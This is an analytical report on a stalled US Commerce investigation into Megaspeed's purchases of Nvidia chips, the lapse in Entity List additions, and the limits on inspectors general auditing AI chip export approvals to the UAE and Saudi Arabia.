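Commerce agents often talk to companies about their cases. These agents were alarmed by Teter's statement that Kessler, their superior, had given Nvidia permission to contact them, according to an extract from the New York Times in *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* reported that the agents hadn't ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject of the investigation.

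The agents refused the meeting and forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case according to the rules. A Commerce official said Kessler never ordered the agents to meet Nvidia or share information.

Bloomberg's sources described the restrictions that followed as highly unusual. BIS staff had to send every request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a requirement that applied to no other company. They also couldn't mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in outside communications. Both restrictions have possible innocent explanations. Investigators normally keep quiet about suspects, and a manager might want a single point of contact with a company whose lawyer has started emailing agents, though in this case the contact was Kessler, the official Nvidia was already calling.

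The reason for the transfer to Justice is less clear. In their statement, Commerce and Justice presented it as the step after the site visit, but gave no date and didn't mention Teter's email. Justice normally joins a BIS investigation when it turns criminal. But according to the New York Times, Commerce officials discussed Nvidia's contact among themselves and told other agencies about it, and Justice then asked BIS to pause. So Justice may have taken over partly to protect the case from interference, which would not have been a favour to Nvidia. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the order of events, but the order alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

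The pause may still have helped Megaspeed. BIS could have restricted the company's access to American technology without waiting for a prosecution, as NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* noted. Bloomberg's sources said BIS had enough evidence to proceed but made no further progress after the pause.

Megaspeed was still receiving Nvidia hardware five months after Nvidia put it on its "no sell" list. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia may have sold the processors earlier, or to a server maker that supplied Megaspeed, so the imports don't prove that Nvidia ignored its own list. An auditor could ask whether BIS knew about the imports.

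Nvidia had told the government that its inspections found Megaspeed's hardware where it should be. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records suggested that Nvidia had left out 50,000 units that Megaspeed bought through other suppliers. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips it found.

Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance, Hindustan Times reported. It also says Teter didn't know about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang when he called Kessler. BIS says it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book".

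Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It also says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities found no violations, and that Singapore closed its investigation without taking action against the company. The Commerce and Justice departments didn't give the result of the June 2025 check in their statement, so outsiders can't confirm Megaspeed's account of it.

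### How much Megaspeed bought

Estimates of Megaspeed's business with Nvidia range from $4.8 billion to $13.3 billion, partly because some count contracts rather than purchases. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Warren and Chris Coons wrote that the company had bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced chips since June 2024. The Standard reported that Reuters had found $13.3 billion of contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware. CBS News wrote that Megaspeed "bought up to $13 billion worth" of servers, a figure that probably comes from the same or similar records. However, a company may not receive all the goods it contracts to buy.

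The technology news site The Information, citing people close to Alice Huang, reported that an estimated $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had allegedly reached Chinese companies since 2023 through businesses linked to her. This third figure concerns where the chips went, so it shouldn't be added to the purchase figures or used to check them. The safest reading is that Megaspeed signed contracts worth about $13 billion and that the value of the deliveries is uncertain.

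### Cases that "died inside Commerce"

Megaspeed was allegedly one of many stalled cases. Four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. One source put the number at "50 or 60" and said the cases were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia's executives. Another official said cases on some large exporters "just went away".

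Frustrated investigators reportedly began sending leads to the FBI. A former law enforcement official cited the case of Super Micro, a California server maker. BIS began that investigation, and the Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. He denies the charges. A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he interfered in cases "completely false".

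The claim that many cases stalled has better support than the specific number, which comes from one unnamed person. It is also unclear how many of the cases were strong. Some may have stalled because investigators routinely drop weak leads, or because BIS was losing experienced staff. If the account of the FBI is right, some of the cases continued elsewhere.

In its defence, the government pointed out in the joint statement that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under Trump, and that penalties in export control cases had risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. But prosecutors may have brought some of those charges because BIS's investigators went to the FBI. The penalties cover all kinds of exports, so they don't show how BIS treated cases involving Nvidia.

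An auditor could settle much of this using BIS's case files. The auditor could list every investigation involving Nvidia chips that was open in January 2025, find out who closed or delayed each one and why, and compare the results with similar cases involving other companies. If, in a hypothetical example, 50 of 60 Nvidia cases stalled but only 10 of 60 similar cases did, a staff shortage would be a poor explanation for the difference.

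### The gap in Entity List additions

BIS added no companies to the Entity List for about 13 and a half months, from 9 October 2025 until it filed the rule on Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. CBS News later put the gap at 18 months, which conflicts with its own earlier report. That report cited the Federal Register for the October date and quoted a former official who said BIS hadn't gone a whole year without an addition in 18 years. The 18-month figure may come from mistaking those years for months.

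Another former employee described the halt in additions as "just a complete stop". That description fits the period after October 2025, but not Lutnick's first eight months in office.

The End-User Review Committee decides on additions to the list by majority vote, according to the Federal Register (2025), so Lutnick doesn't formally control it alone. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury are also members. Under these rules, the others could have outvoted Commerce. Yet other agencies reportedly proposed listing Megaspeed and Commerce didn't act, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that "Commerce has the pen". The committee's records should show whether anyone formally proposed listing Megaspeed, when, and whether the proposal came to a vote.

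Diplomacy is the most likely reason for the gap. The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* described Reuters reports that Commerce held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 others for fear of raising tensions with China. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Export Decision Reportedly Draws Democrats’ Question* reported that Trump said in November that Lutnick "might have delayed it" because "you could have a blowup with China". Trump seemed to be guessing at Lutnick's reasons rather than recalling an instruction. Bessent, however, said Trump had made it very clear that China shouldn't get Nvidia's more advanced chips.

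BIS eventually listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open, so an open case doesn't by itself rule out a listing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but didn't say Megaspeed had diverted anything. BIS could have acted on the same standard earlier if it had the same evidence.

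Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips. BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends its control to more foreign-made goods, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The listing therefore matters for those chips, because BIS will now presume it should refuse a licence.

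### The questions about Cantor Fitzgerald

Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald until February 2025, when he joined the government and transferred his ownership to trusts for his adult children. His sons now lead the firm. Three members of Congress asked, in a letter published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), whether the firm's interests had influenced his decisions on chip exports. They requested documents by 1 December.

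The Democrats first asked about Cantor's Nvidia shares. Cantor reported holding about $1.2 billion worth when Lutnick took office, and the number of shares fell by nearly half between September 2025 and March 2026, according to a CNBC analysis summarised in UA.News' *US Democrats request documents from Cantor Fitzgerald over Nvidia*. During those months, officials were examining whether Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang. The Democrats suggested that the delay in restricting Megaspeed had propped up Nvidia's share price while Cantor reduced its holding.

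According to the Democrats' letter, the original holding was more than 3.5 million shares worth over $1.3 billion. That works out to about $370 a share, but Nvidia was trading at around $140 at the time. One of the numbers may be wrong, or the value may include options.

Outlook India reported that Cantor's holding was worth about $310 million at the end of March 2026. At March prices, the shares Cantor held in September would have been worth about $600 million. If these figures are comparable with the original $1.2 billion, Cantor probably sold a large part of its holding before September.

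Cantor says it has no material position of its own in Nvidia and bought most of the shares to hedge equity swaps for clients. In a typical swap, a client pays Cantor a fee and receives any gain in a share's price. If Nvidia rises by $10, Cantor owes the client $10 but makes $10 on the share it holds, so a fully hedged firm gains little from a higher price. It sells the shares when the client ends the swap. Cantor's contracts would show whether its shares matched its swaps. CNBC found no evidence that Lutnick's sons had inside information.

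The hedging explanation doesn't cover Cantor's data centre clients. One of them will operate a data centre in Malaysia that is due to open in 2027 and expected to supply computing power to a Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report described by Hindustan Times. The Democrats asked whether such business gave Lutnick a reason to resist tighter rules on rented chips. Cantor calls the claim of influence baseless and says it has no role in export control or Entity List decisions. Commerce says Lutnick divested and followed his ethics agreement, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026). None of the congressional inquiries has established that he acted to benefit his family.

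### Four explanations and the records that could separate them

A stalled investigation looks much the same from a BIS agent's desk whether the cause is lawful or not.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful policy direction | The President or Secretary delayed listings to avoid a dispute with China | Written instructions; National Security Council minutes; End-User Review Committee votes |
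| Poor management | Kessler insisted on approving more than he could handle | Case files and approval dates for Nvidia and other companies |
| Conflict of interest | Lutnick took part in a decision that could benefit his family's firm | Ethics agreement; recusals; calendars; Cantor's contracts |
| Obstruction | Someone deliberately impeded an investigation for an improper purpose | Emails; phone logs; orders to agents; testimony about intent |

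More than one of these could be true. A Secretary might delay a listing on the President's orders and also have a relative who benefits.

The President can decide that good relations with China matter more than adding companies to the Entity List, and an inspector general can't call that misconduct. A written instruction from before the delay would be strong evidence that this was the reason for it. A justification written in November 2026 would be much weaker evidence. Policy towards China also wouldn't explain an order to drop one investigation as a favour to an American company.

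Former staff gave CBS News some evidence of poor management. One said that Kessler "made everything go through him" and then asked for memos with options that he could take to "a decision maker". If he treated all companies this way, his control over contacts with Nvidia may have been part of the same habit that slowed licensing. But Bloomberg's sources said the restriction on contacts applied only to Nvidia. The written instructions, if there were any, would show whether it also covered other companies.

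An official can have a conflict of interest even without proof that money changed a decision. The main federal criminal law on conflicts bars officials from taking part in certain matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. It doesn't automatically cover adult children, so Lutnick's transfer to their trusts may have removed that legal problem. Under separate ethics rules, officials should consider stepping aside when a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. A reviewer would need to know which matters Lutnick's ethics agreement covered, whether he recused himself from any, and whether his calendar shows that he stayed out of them.

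Obstruction is the hardest to prove because it generally depends on intent. Teter's email and Kessler's reply are important evidence, but according to published accounts, Kessler told the agents to do their jobs properly. The call between the two men may matter more, but there may be no record of what they said. Warren and Coons asked the administration to preserve records of the call, the correspondence and the decision to transfer or suspend the investigation.

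### What the insiders can prove

An investigator who received an order can usually describe it reliably, but often cannot reliably explain the reason for it. The investigator may not know that the Justice Department asked for a pause or that the White House was negotiating with Beijing. Claims that Kessler or Lutnick wanted to protect Nvidia therefore need better evidence than the frustration of people who worked for them.

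It is also unclear how many witnesses there are, because CBS News, Bloomberg and the New York Times may have spoken to some of the same people. The sources feared retaliation, which is a plausible reason to stay anonymous, but readers can't check what jobs they held or why they left.

The August 2025 contact is the best-supported claim. Several news organisations reported it, a Commerce official who defended Kessler also described it, and Nvidia did not deny it but explained why it talks to officials. The evidence for improper influence on the investigation is much weaker.

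### How the criminal case could limit an inspector general

Prosecutors often ask other investigators to wait, because every interview produces a statement that defence lawyers may later compare with the witness's testimony, and questions can alert a suspect. BIS reportedly stopped its own work on Megaspeed after such a request. Justice could also ask Commerce's OIG to wait. The Inspector General Act doesn't oblige the OIG to agree, but an inspector general would be reluctant to damage a smuggling or spying case to finish a report on management.

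An open case also makes interviews harder, because Commerce employees who fear prosecution can invoke their right not to incriminate themselves. The OIG generally can't force them to answer unless prosecutors promise not to use the answers against them, which prosecutors may not want to do while they are still deciding whom to charge.

The OIG could respond by narrowing its review, leaving prosecutors to determine whether Megaspeed smuggled chips. It could then examine how Commerce handled other investigations, or why the End-User Review Committee added nobody for 13 months. It could also copy emails and calendars now and hold the interviews later, although by then more of the witnesses may have left the government and be free to refuse to be interviewed.

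Commerce's inspector general would still have trouble finding out why Justice asked BIS to pause. Some of the answer should be in BIS's emails, but the rest is in Justice's files, which the inspector general has no right to audit.

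## An earlier test: the review of the 2019 Gulf arms sales, and the independence of inspectors general

In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency so that about $8.1 billion of arms could go to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan without the usual wait for Congress. The State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, then had to review a decision by the head of his own department. President Trump removed Linick in May 2020, but the inspector general's office finished the review and published it that August.

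### How the emergency worked

The Arms Export Control Act requires the State Department to notify Congress before it approves a large arms sale. *Inspector General Reviews U.S. Arms Sales* (Abramson, 2020) gives the thresholds for countries such as Saudi Arabia as $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other equipment. Congress then has 30 days to try to block the sale. By custom, State consults the responsible committees informally before it formally notifies Congress, and it generally doesn't go ahead while a member has a "hold" on the sale.

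Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of the 22 sales that Pompeo included in the emergency declaration, and six of those holds were more than a year old. The held sales included at least $3.8 billion of precision-guided weapons and related items. Members were worried mainly about the Saudi-led coalition's air strikes in Yemen. The United Nations estimated that these strikes caused 10,852 civilian casualties between March 2015 and November 2018.

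The act lets the President waive the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires the immediate supply of arms. Presidents Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush had each done so once. Pompeo certified an emergency using authority the President had delegated, citing threats from Iran. Congress passed three bills to stop the sales, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

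### What the reviewers found

On 20 June 2019, Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Linick to investigate. His staff did most of the work between October and December, when they conducted 46 interviews and read the department's files. The committee's chairman, Engel (2020), later sent the full report to its members.

The reviewers found that Pompeo had followed the legal procedure for declaring an emergency. The act requires a certification with a detailed justification that describes the emergency and the national security interests at stake, and Pompeo had supplied one. But the act doesn't define "emergency", and the reviewers declined to judge whether Iran's threats amounted to one or whether the sales were good policy.

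The inspector general's office was more critical of how State had handled the danger to civilians. It found that the department "did not fully assess risks" or take enough steps to reduce civilian casualties and legal concerns when it approved the precision-guided weapons. State disagreed that it had to take those steps. In response, the office changed the wording to match State's own records and added evidence, but kept the finding. The details and the office's only recommendation are in a classified annex.

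The reviewers also looked at sales that were too small for State to have to notify Congress. State had approved 4,221 of these to Saudi Arabia and the UAE since January 2017, worth $11.2 billion, which is more than the emergency package. Some included parts for precision-guided weapons, which was legal even though members of Congress had placed holds on larger sales of similar items. A review of AI chips could have a similar gap if it covered only licence applications, because suppliers can ship chips to many data centres abroad without a licence.

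### Was there really an emergency?

The reviewers didn't answer this question, but their timeline of officials' decisions gave both sides evidence. In late March 2019, holds were blocking 16 sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Pompeo asked his staff how the department could proceed, and on 3 April they proposed an emergency declaration. On 4 May, after reading drafts, he told them to finish the process by 24 May. He made the formal decision on 23 May.

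Deliveries were also slow. When the reviewers checked in late 2019, buyers had received everything they were due in only 4 of the 22 cases. The department expected deliveries in another 5 to begin in 2020 or later.

Engel and Representative Andy Levin wrote to Clarke Cooper, the assistant secretary who had told Congress in 2019 that there was an emergency. Abramson reported that they were concerned the timeline made his testimony untrue. The timeline raises doubts about the department's claim of an emergency, because officials had seven weeks to prepare and the act is meant for arms that a country needs immediately.

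Cooper defended his testimony in a letter on 17 August 2020. He also cited the UAE's recent move to normalize relations with Israel as a sign that the sales had been wise. The move might support the policy, but it isn't evidence of an emergency 15 months earlier.

The department's officials gave the reviewers a better argument. They said that staff had been citing Iranian threats as the basis for the declaration since April, and that Pompeo's formal decision coincided with an increase in threatening activity. A government can reasonably prepare for a crisis before it peaks, and announcing a sale may deter an attack even if the weapons arrive much later. The holds seem to have led officials to look for a way around Congress, but they may also have sincerely believed that the threat was urgent.

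Commerce's inspector general could put together a similar timeline for chip licences. For example, auditors might find that BIS's analysis of a buyer was dated two weeks after a senior official approved the sale.

### Linick's removal

Linick's office began asking to interview Pompeo in late 2019. In February 2020, Pompeo sent a written statement instead, citing his travel schedule. Reviewers can learn much less from a statement than from an interview, because they can't immediately follow up on a vague answer.

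On 15 May 2020 Trump appointed Stephen Akard as acting inspector general in Linick's place. Some people suspected the arms review was one reason for Linick's removal, and Engel was still looking for evidence of a connection that August. The report gives no reason for the removal.

The reviewers had finished their main work five months before Linick was removed, so his removal could not have stopped them from gathering most of their evidence. It could still have affected what they published, but Akard recused himself and gave Diana Shaw, the deputy inspector general, full authority over the review. Akard's resignation took effect on 7 August, and Shaw issued the report three days later.

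### The fight over what Congress could read

The department wanted to withhold parts of the report from the public and parts of the annex from Congress. It claimed that some passages were sensitive, that others revealed internal deliberations, and that some might be subject to executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep certain executive branch information confidential.

Shaw wrote that the department had removed relatively little from the main report, which Congress received in full. But the department's cuts to the annex had removed significant information that readers needed to understand the finding on civilian casualties and the recommendation. Members of Congress therefore couldn't fully evaluate the report's most serious criticism, even when they read the annex in the secure room.

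Shaw preferred to release as much as possible but said she couldn't overrule a claim of privilege, because the privilege belonged to the department. The department also asserted that the Secretary could order her office to withhold the information even without a final claim of privilege. It said it was willing to discuss access with Congress. Engel thought some of the cuts to the annex might be improper and planned to ask the department to let members see the missing material.

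No provision of the Inspector General Act lets a department withhold such information from Congress, but executive privilege rests on the Constitution. Commerce could also claim privilege if an audit of chip licences described advice to Secretary Lutnick or messages from the White House. The OIG could complete the audit and still be unable to give Congress the part that explains who made the decision.

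### Where the comparison with chips fails

BIS licenses AI chips under ECRA, which has no equivalent of the 30-day wait that Pompeo waived. BIS therefore approved nearly 879,000 chips for Chinese companies without having to declare an emergency. The finding that Pompeo acted lawfully does not show whether those licences were lawful. An auditor would have to check them against ECRA, the EAR and the January 2026 rule.

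In some ways that is easier. The people who reviewed Pompeo's decision had to apply a statute that didn't define its most important word, whereas the January rule requires exporters to supply specific certifications, and an inspector can check whether they did. But the harm from chips is much harder to trace. State could draw on years of reports about coalition air strikes, and journalists had linked several of the worst to bombs that American companies may have made. If a Chinese company used H200s to help design a weapon, there might be no visible evidence.

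The criticism about civilian casualties applies more easily to chip exports. An auditor could fault BIS in the same way if every chip licence had the required certifications but nobody had examined what the buyer might do with the chips.

### What the law says about removal

The Senate must confirm the Commerce inspector general, but the President can remove an inspector general without its approval. In 2020 Trump removed two inspectors general because he had lost confidence in them, and he refused to give Congress the fuller reasons it demanded, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress responded by amending the law in 2022.

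The President must now notify Congress 30 days before removing an inspector general and give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The requirement doesn't limit what those reasons can be, so a President could apparently write that an inspector general had spent too much time auditing chip licences, wait 30 days and remove the inspector general. Members of Congress could protest during that time but would have to pass a new law to prevent the removal.

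### The removals of January 2025

Trump fired 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, as Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reported. They received two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress did not receive the required notice or detailed reasons. The White House called the fired officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

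Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, including those of Defense and State, whose departments help review chip licences. A new joint review of export controls would therefore need the help of two offices whose leaders Trump had fired.

The Justice Department argued that the law lets the President remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". It pointed out that the notice requirement is in a separate sentence from the removal power, according to an Associated Press story published by AM 920 The Answer, *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. It also argued that limits on removal violate the President's constitutional powers. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general, took the government's side in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, arguing that the Constitution lets the President remove officials at will with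 only narrow exceptions, none of which applied.

In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. She still refused to reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give Congress proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. She didn't consider losing those 30 days in office an irreparable harm that would justify a court order. She put off deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case about the Federal Trade Commission.

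The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It ruled six to three that Congress couldn't limit the President to removing the commissioners "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) expects the decision to affect many other commissions, but notes that the court ruled only on this one.

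The decision doesn't settle whether Congress can require notice before the President removes an inspector general. The government can argue that a President who has to wait 30 days can't remove someone at will. The fired inspectors general can answer that they want only an explanation to Congress first, not limits on the President's reasons for removing them. Their argument is narrower than the one the Supreme Court rejected, but the court's broad view of presidential power probably makes it harder to win.

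In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for a decision without a trial, with a conference in late August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated on 22 July, lists no appeal. Unless she or a higher court orders a stronger remedy, a President who ignores the notice requirement risks little more than an order for back pay.

### Who runs the Commerce OIG

The Commerce OIG has changed leaders repeatedly since January 2024, when its inspector general resigned:

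| Date | Leader | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2024 | Peggy Gustafson | Inspector General |
| January 2024 | Roderick Anderson | Acting Inspector General |
| May 2024 | Jill Baisinger | Acting Inspector General |
| January 2025 | Roderick Anderson | Acting Inspector General |
| By spring 2026 | Duane Townsend | Performing the Duties of Inspector General |

Official biographies from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General confirm the titles. Anderson had been deputy inspector general since July 2019, according to *Acting Inspector General*, and Baisinger had held senior posts in the inspector general offices at State and the Interior, according to her biography. The dates of the changes up to January 2025 come mainly from *Removed Acting Commerce IG Returns in Wake of Trump’s IG Purge*, an article by POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability.

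According to POGO, a House committee had been investigating claims that Gustafson retaliated against a whistleblower in her office. In 2024 the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat asked President Biden to replace Anderson because he was "entangled in the allegations", though they disclosed little about his role. Biden appointed Baisinger, but Trump removed her in January 2025, which put Anderson back in charge. POGO couldn't establish whether Trump had intended this.

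The episode is relevant to chip exports because much of the evidence about BIS comes from insiders. A BIS employee who read about it might rather call a reporter than the OIG, although Townsend wasn't one of the officials POGO described.

Townsend is a career investigator who joined the office in 2013 after 22 years in the Army, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Performing the Duties of Inspector General*. His biography doesn't give the date he took over or the legal authority for his role. Wikipedia's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Office of Inspector General* gives his start date as 7 July 2025, but no official source confirms this. He signed the office's report to Congress for the six months to March 2026 as "Performing the Duties of Inspector General".

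The legal basis for Townsend's role is unclear. The President can choose an acting inspector general from the employees of any inspector general's office, and Townsend was one. But his title isn't "Acting Inspector General". Federal law limits how long someone can serve in an acting role, and departments often use "performing the duties" for an official who does the work of a vacant post without formally being its acting head. That may be the case here, but Commerce would have to publish the appointment or delegation to settle it.

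### Does temporary leadership weaken the office?

A temporary leader has good reasons to be cautious. If Townsend wanted the permanent job, he would need the President's nomination. The President can also easily replace an acting inspector general. POGO notes that it is unclear whether the notice requirement protected Baisinger, whom the Senate had never confirmed.

Government Executive reported that Trump had replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices by September 2025. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Other acting inspectors general could easily conclude that Trump replaced Rocque because of the complaint, though these facts don't prove it.

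However, the Commerce OIG published its two critical audits of BIS's end-use checks in May and June 2026, after Townsend took over, and kept its main conclusions when BIS objected. Elsewhere in the department, it found that the Census Bureau hadn't done enough to make one of its main surveys reliable, and made 17 recommendations. An OIG investigation also led a patent office employee to agree to pay $500,000 to settle conflict-of-interest allegations.

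These are signs that the office is working, but none required it to challenge Lutnick personally. Both BIS audits covered periods that ended before he took office, so political appointees could accept much of the criticism without admitting fault themselves. The OIG's open evaluation of chip exports to the Gulf is a harder test because it concerns sales that Lutnick's department approved.

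## The Gulf chip approvals and the inspector general's open evaluation

The OIG's 2026 work plan contains one project on AI chip exports, which covers how BIS oversees sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where two companies have permission to buy some of Nvidia's best chips. Democrats in Congress also want inspectors general to determine whether an investment in a Trump family business helped one of those companies get its chips.

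### How the approvals developed

In May 2025 President Trump agreed to let the UAE buy large numbers of American AI chips. In a letter dated 11 February 2026, fifteen House Democrats put the total at 500,000, including 100,000 for G42, an AI company whose controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026). The total may be a yearly figure, since the letter cites a Reuters headline about "millions" of chips.

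The agreement didn't replace export licences. BIS gave permission for G42 and Humain of Saudi Arabia that November. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which Air Freight News reprinted on 20 November 2025, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, an advanced model in Nvidia's Blackwell series. Malaysian trade records value the GB300s that Megaspeed imported that month at about $45,000 each. At that price, each company's full allowance would cost about $1.6 billion.

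In July 2026 BIS eased its controls on the UAE. The EAR group countries by how far the United States trusts them with sensitive goods. BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which are for countries that raise concerns about the spread of weapons, and into A:5, the group for the closest U.S. partners. Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks objected in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They overstated the change a little by describing D:3 and D:4 as subject to arms embargoes, when the embargoed countries are in D:5.

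After the move, the UAE's government and companies that BIS has approved can receive chips under the Strategic Trade Authorization licence exception. In a letter the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August, Senator Warren wrote that G42 is one of these companies. She also wrote that the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the international groups in which governments coordinate export controls. She cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career staff who warned about diversion.

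The exception may also have ended the conditions on G42's earlier licence, because licence conditions lapse once the same export qualifies for an exception. If Warren is right about G42, the conditions set in November 2025 may have lasted less than eight months, unless BIS repeated them when it approved G42 for the exception. Humain's conditions should still apply, because BIS eased its controls only for the UAE.

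The November 2026 rule then added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, but it probably changed little for G42 because of the exception for approved recipients that Holland & Knight describe. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule also restored older licence requirements for several country groups, including D:4. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, but the UAE had left it in July, which is presumably why BIS had to name the UAE separately.

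The rule's limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, equivalent to about 760 H200s, also applies to G42. Epoch AI rates the B200, which is slightly older than the GB300, at roughly two and a half H200s. If a GB300 is worth at least that much, about 300 of them would reach the limit. That is less than 1% of the chips G42 is allowed to buy.

The UAE could lose its new status. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in the rule that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

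### Which conditions are public

The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't publish them. Outsiders therefore don't know how often the companies must report, what their guards and computer systems must protect against, whether they may rent the chips to Chinese customers below the limit in the November rule, or what BIS would do about a breach.

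Even the limit of 35,000 is imprecise, because the department didn't explain how many of each other chip count as one GB300. If 2.5 H100s counted as one GB300, for example, G42 could buy 87,500 H100s instead. An auditor would need the conversion method to tell whether a company had exceeded its allowance.

The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". BIS may have been explaining finished conditions to the buyers, or it may still have been negotiating them after the department announced the approvals. The dates on the licences and the drafts should show which. The order matters because a buyer has less reason to accept a demanding condition once it knows it will get the chips.

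The table below lists the public conditions, including those from the two 2026 rules.

| Public condition | Record that would show compliance | Who holds it | Can the OIG reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain may each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licences, conversion method and shipment totals | BIS; exporters | Yes, with subpoenas for exporters |
| Both must meet security requirements | Text of the requirements, security plans and inspection reports | BIS; the two companies | BIS's copies, yes; the companies' own files, probably only if they cooperate |
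| Both must report to BIS | The reports, and a log of who read them and when | BIS | Yes |
| BIS will monitor compliance | Trip reports, questions to the companies and decisions about breaches | BIS | Yes |
| Only approved UAE recipients can use the July 2026 exception | Approval files and export records | BIS; exporters | Yes, with subpoenas for exporters |
| Other shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence | Licence files and exporters' checks on the parties | BIS; exporters | Yes, with subpoenas for exporters |
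| A data centre needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Rental contracts, usage logs and customer checks | The data centre; suppliers, for records of the checks | Suppliers' records, yes; the data centre's, probably only if it cooperates |

BIS's own conduct is the easiest part to examine. Commerce OIG (2026) says its authority covers all of the department's programmes and operations, and it already used BIS's inspection records in its June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong. It could examine whether BIS also missed visits in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

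The best evidence about who uses the chips is in the data centres' contracts and logs, which an American subpoena may not reach. Suppliers hold some of it in the records of customer checks that the November rule requires (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, National Law Review, 2026). BIS could also have made access to the logs a condition of the licences, in which case the OIG could read whatever BIS had collected. Otherwise, an auditor could reasonably ask how BIS planned to monitor remote users at all.

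### What members of Congress asked for

Senators Warren and Elissa Slotkin asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate two Trump aides, Steve Witkoff and David Sacks. Both were involved in the decision to allow the exports and reportedly had financial ties to the UAE through cryptocurrency. In December 2025 the inspector general's office confirmed that it was evaluating the request (Chalfant, 2025, *Sacks, Witkoff could face ethics probe over UAE deals*). That didn't commit the office to an investigation. The office could examine the State Department's records of Witkoff's diplomacy, but it has no authority over the White House, where Sacks worked.

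The House Democrats wrote to Commerce's OIG two months later. Their allegations, drawn from press reports, concern World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's sons helped found. According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats, a firm belonging to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the company. About $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities affiliated with Witkoff. G42's chief executive and its general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board. MGX, an investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, then used World Liberty's digital assets to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, shortly before the May 2025 agreement.

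The members asked Duane Townsend, who runs the OIG, about the investment's influence, the White House's role and BIS's risk assessments. They also asked whether anyone in the government had objected and who had approved each licence.

They also asked whether BIS had followed established procedure by letting career staff, rather than political appointees, make the final decisions. They may have assumed that a rule requires this. Past practice may have favoured career staff, but neither President Clinton's order nor part 750 reserves the decision for them. When departments disagree, appeals can take the decision to the department heads and then the President. If auditors found that Kessler had approved G42's licence himself, they couldn't call that alone a breach.

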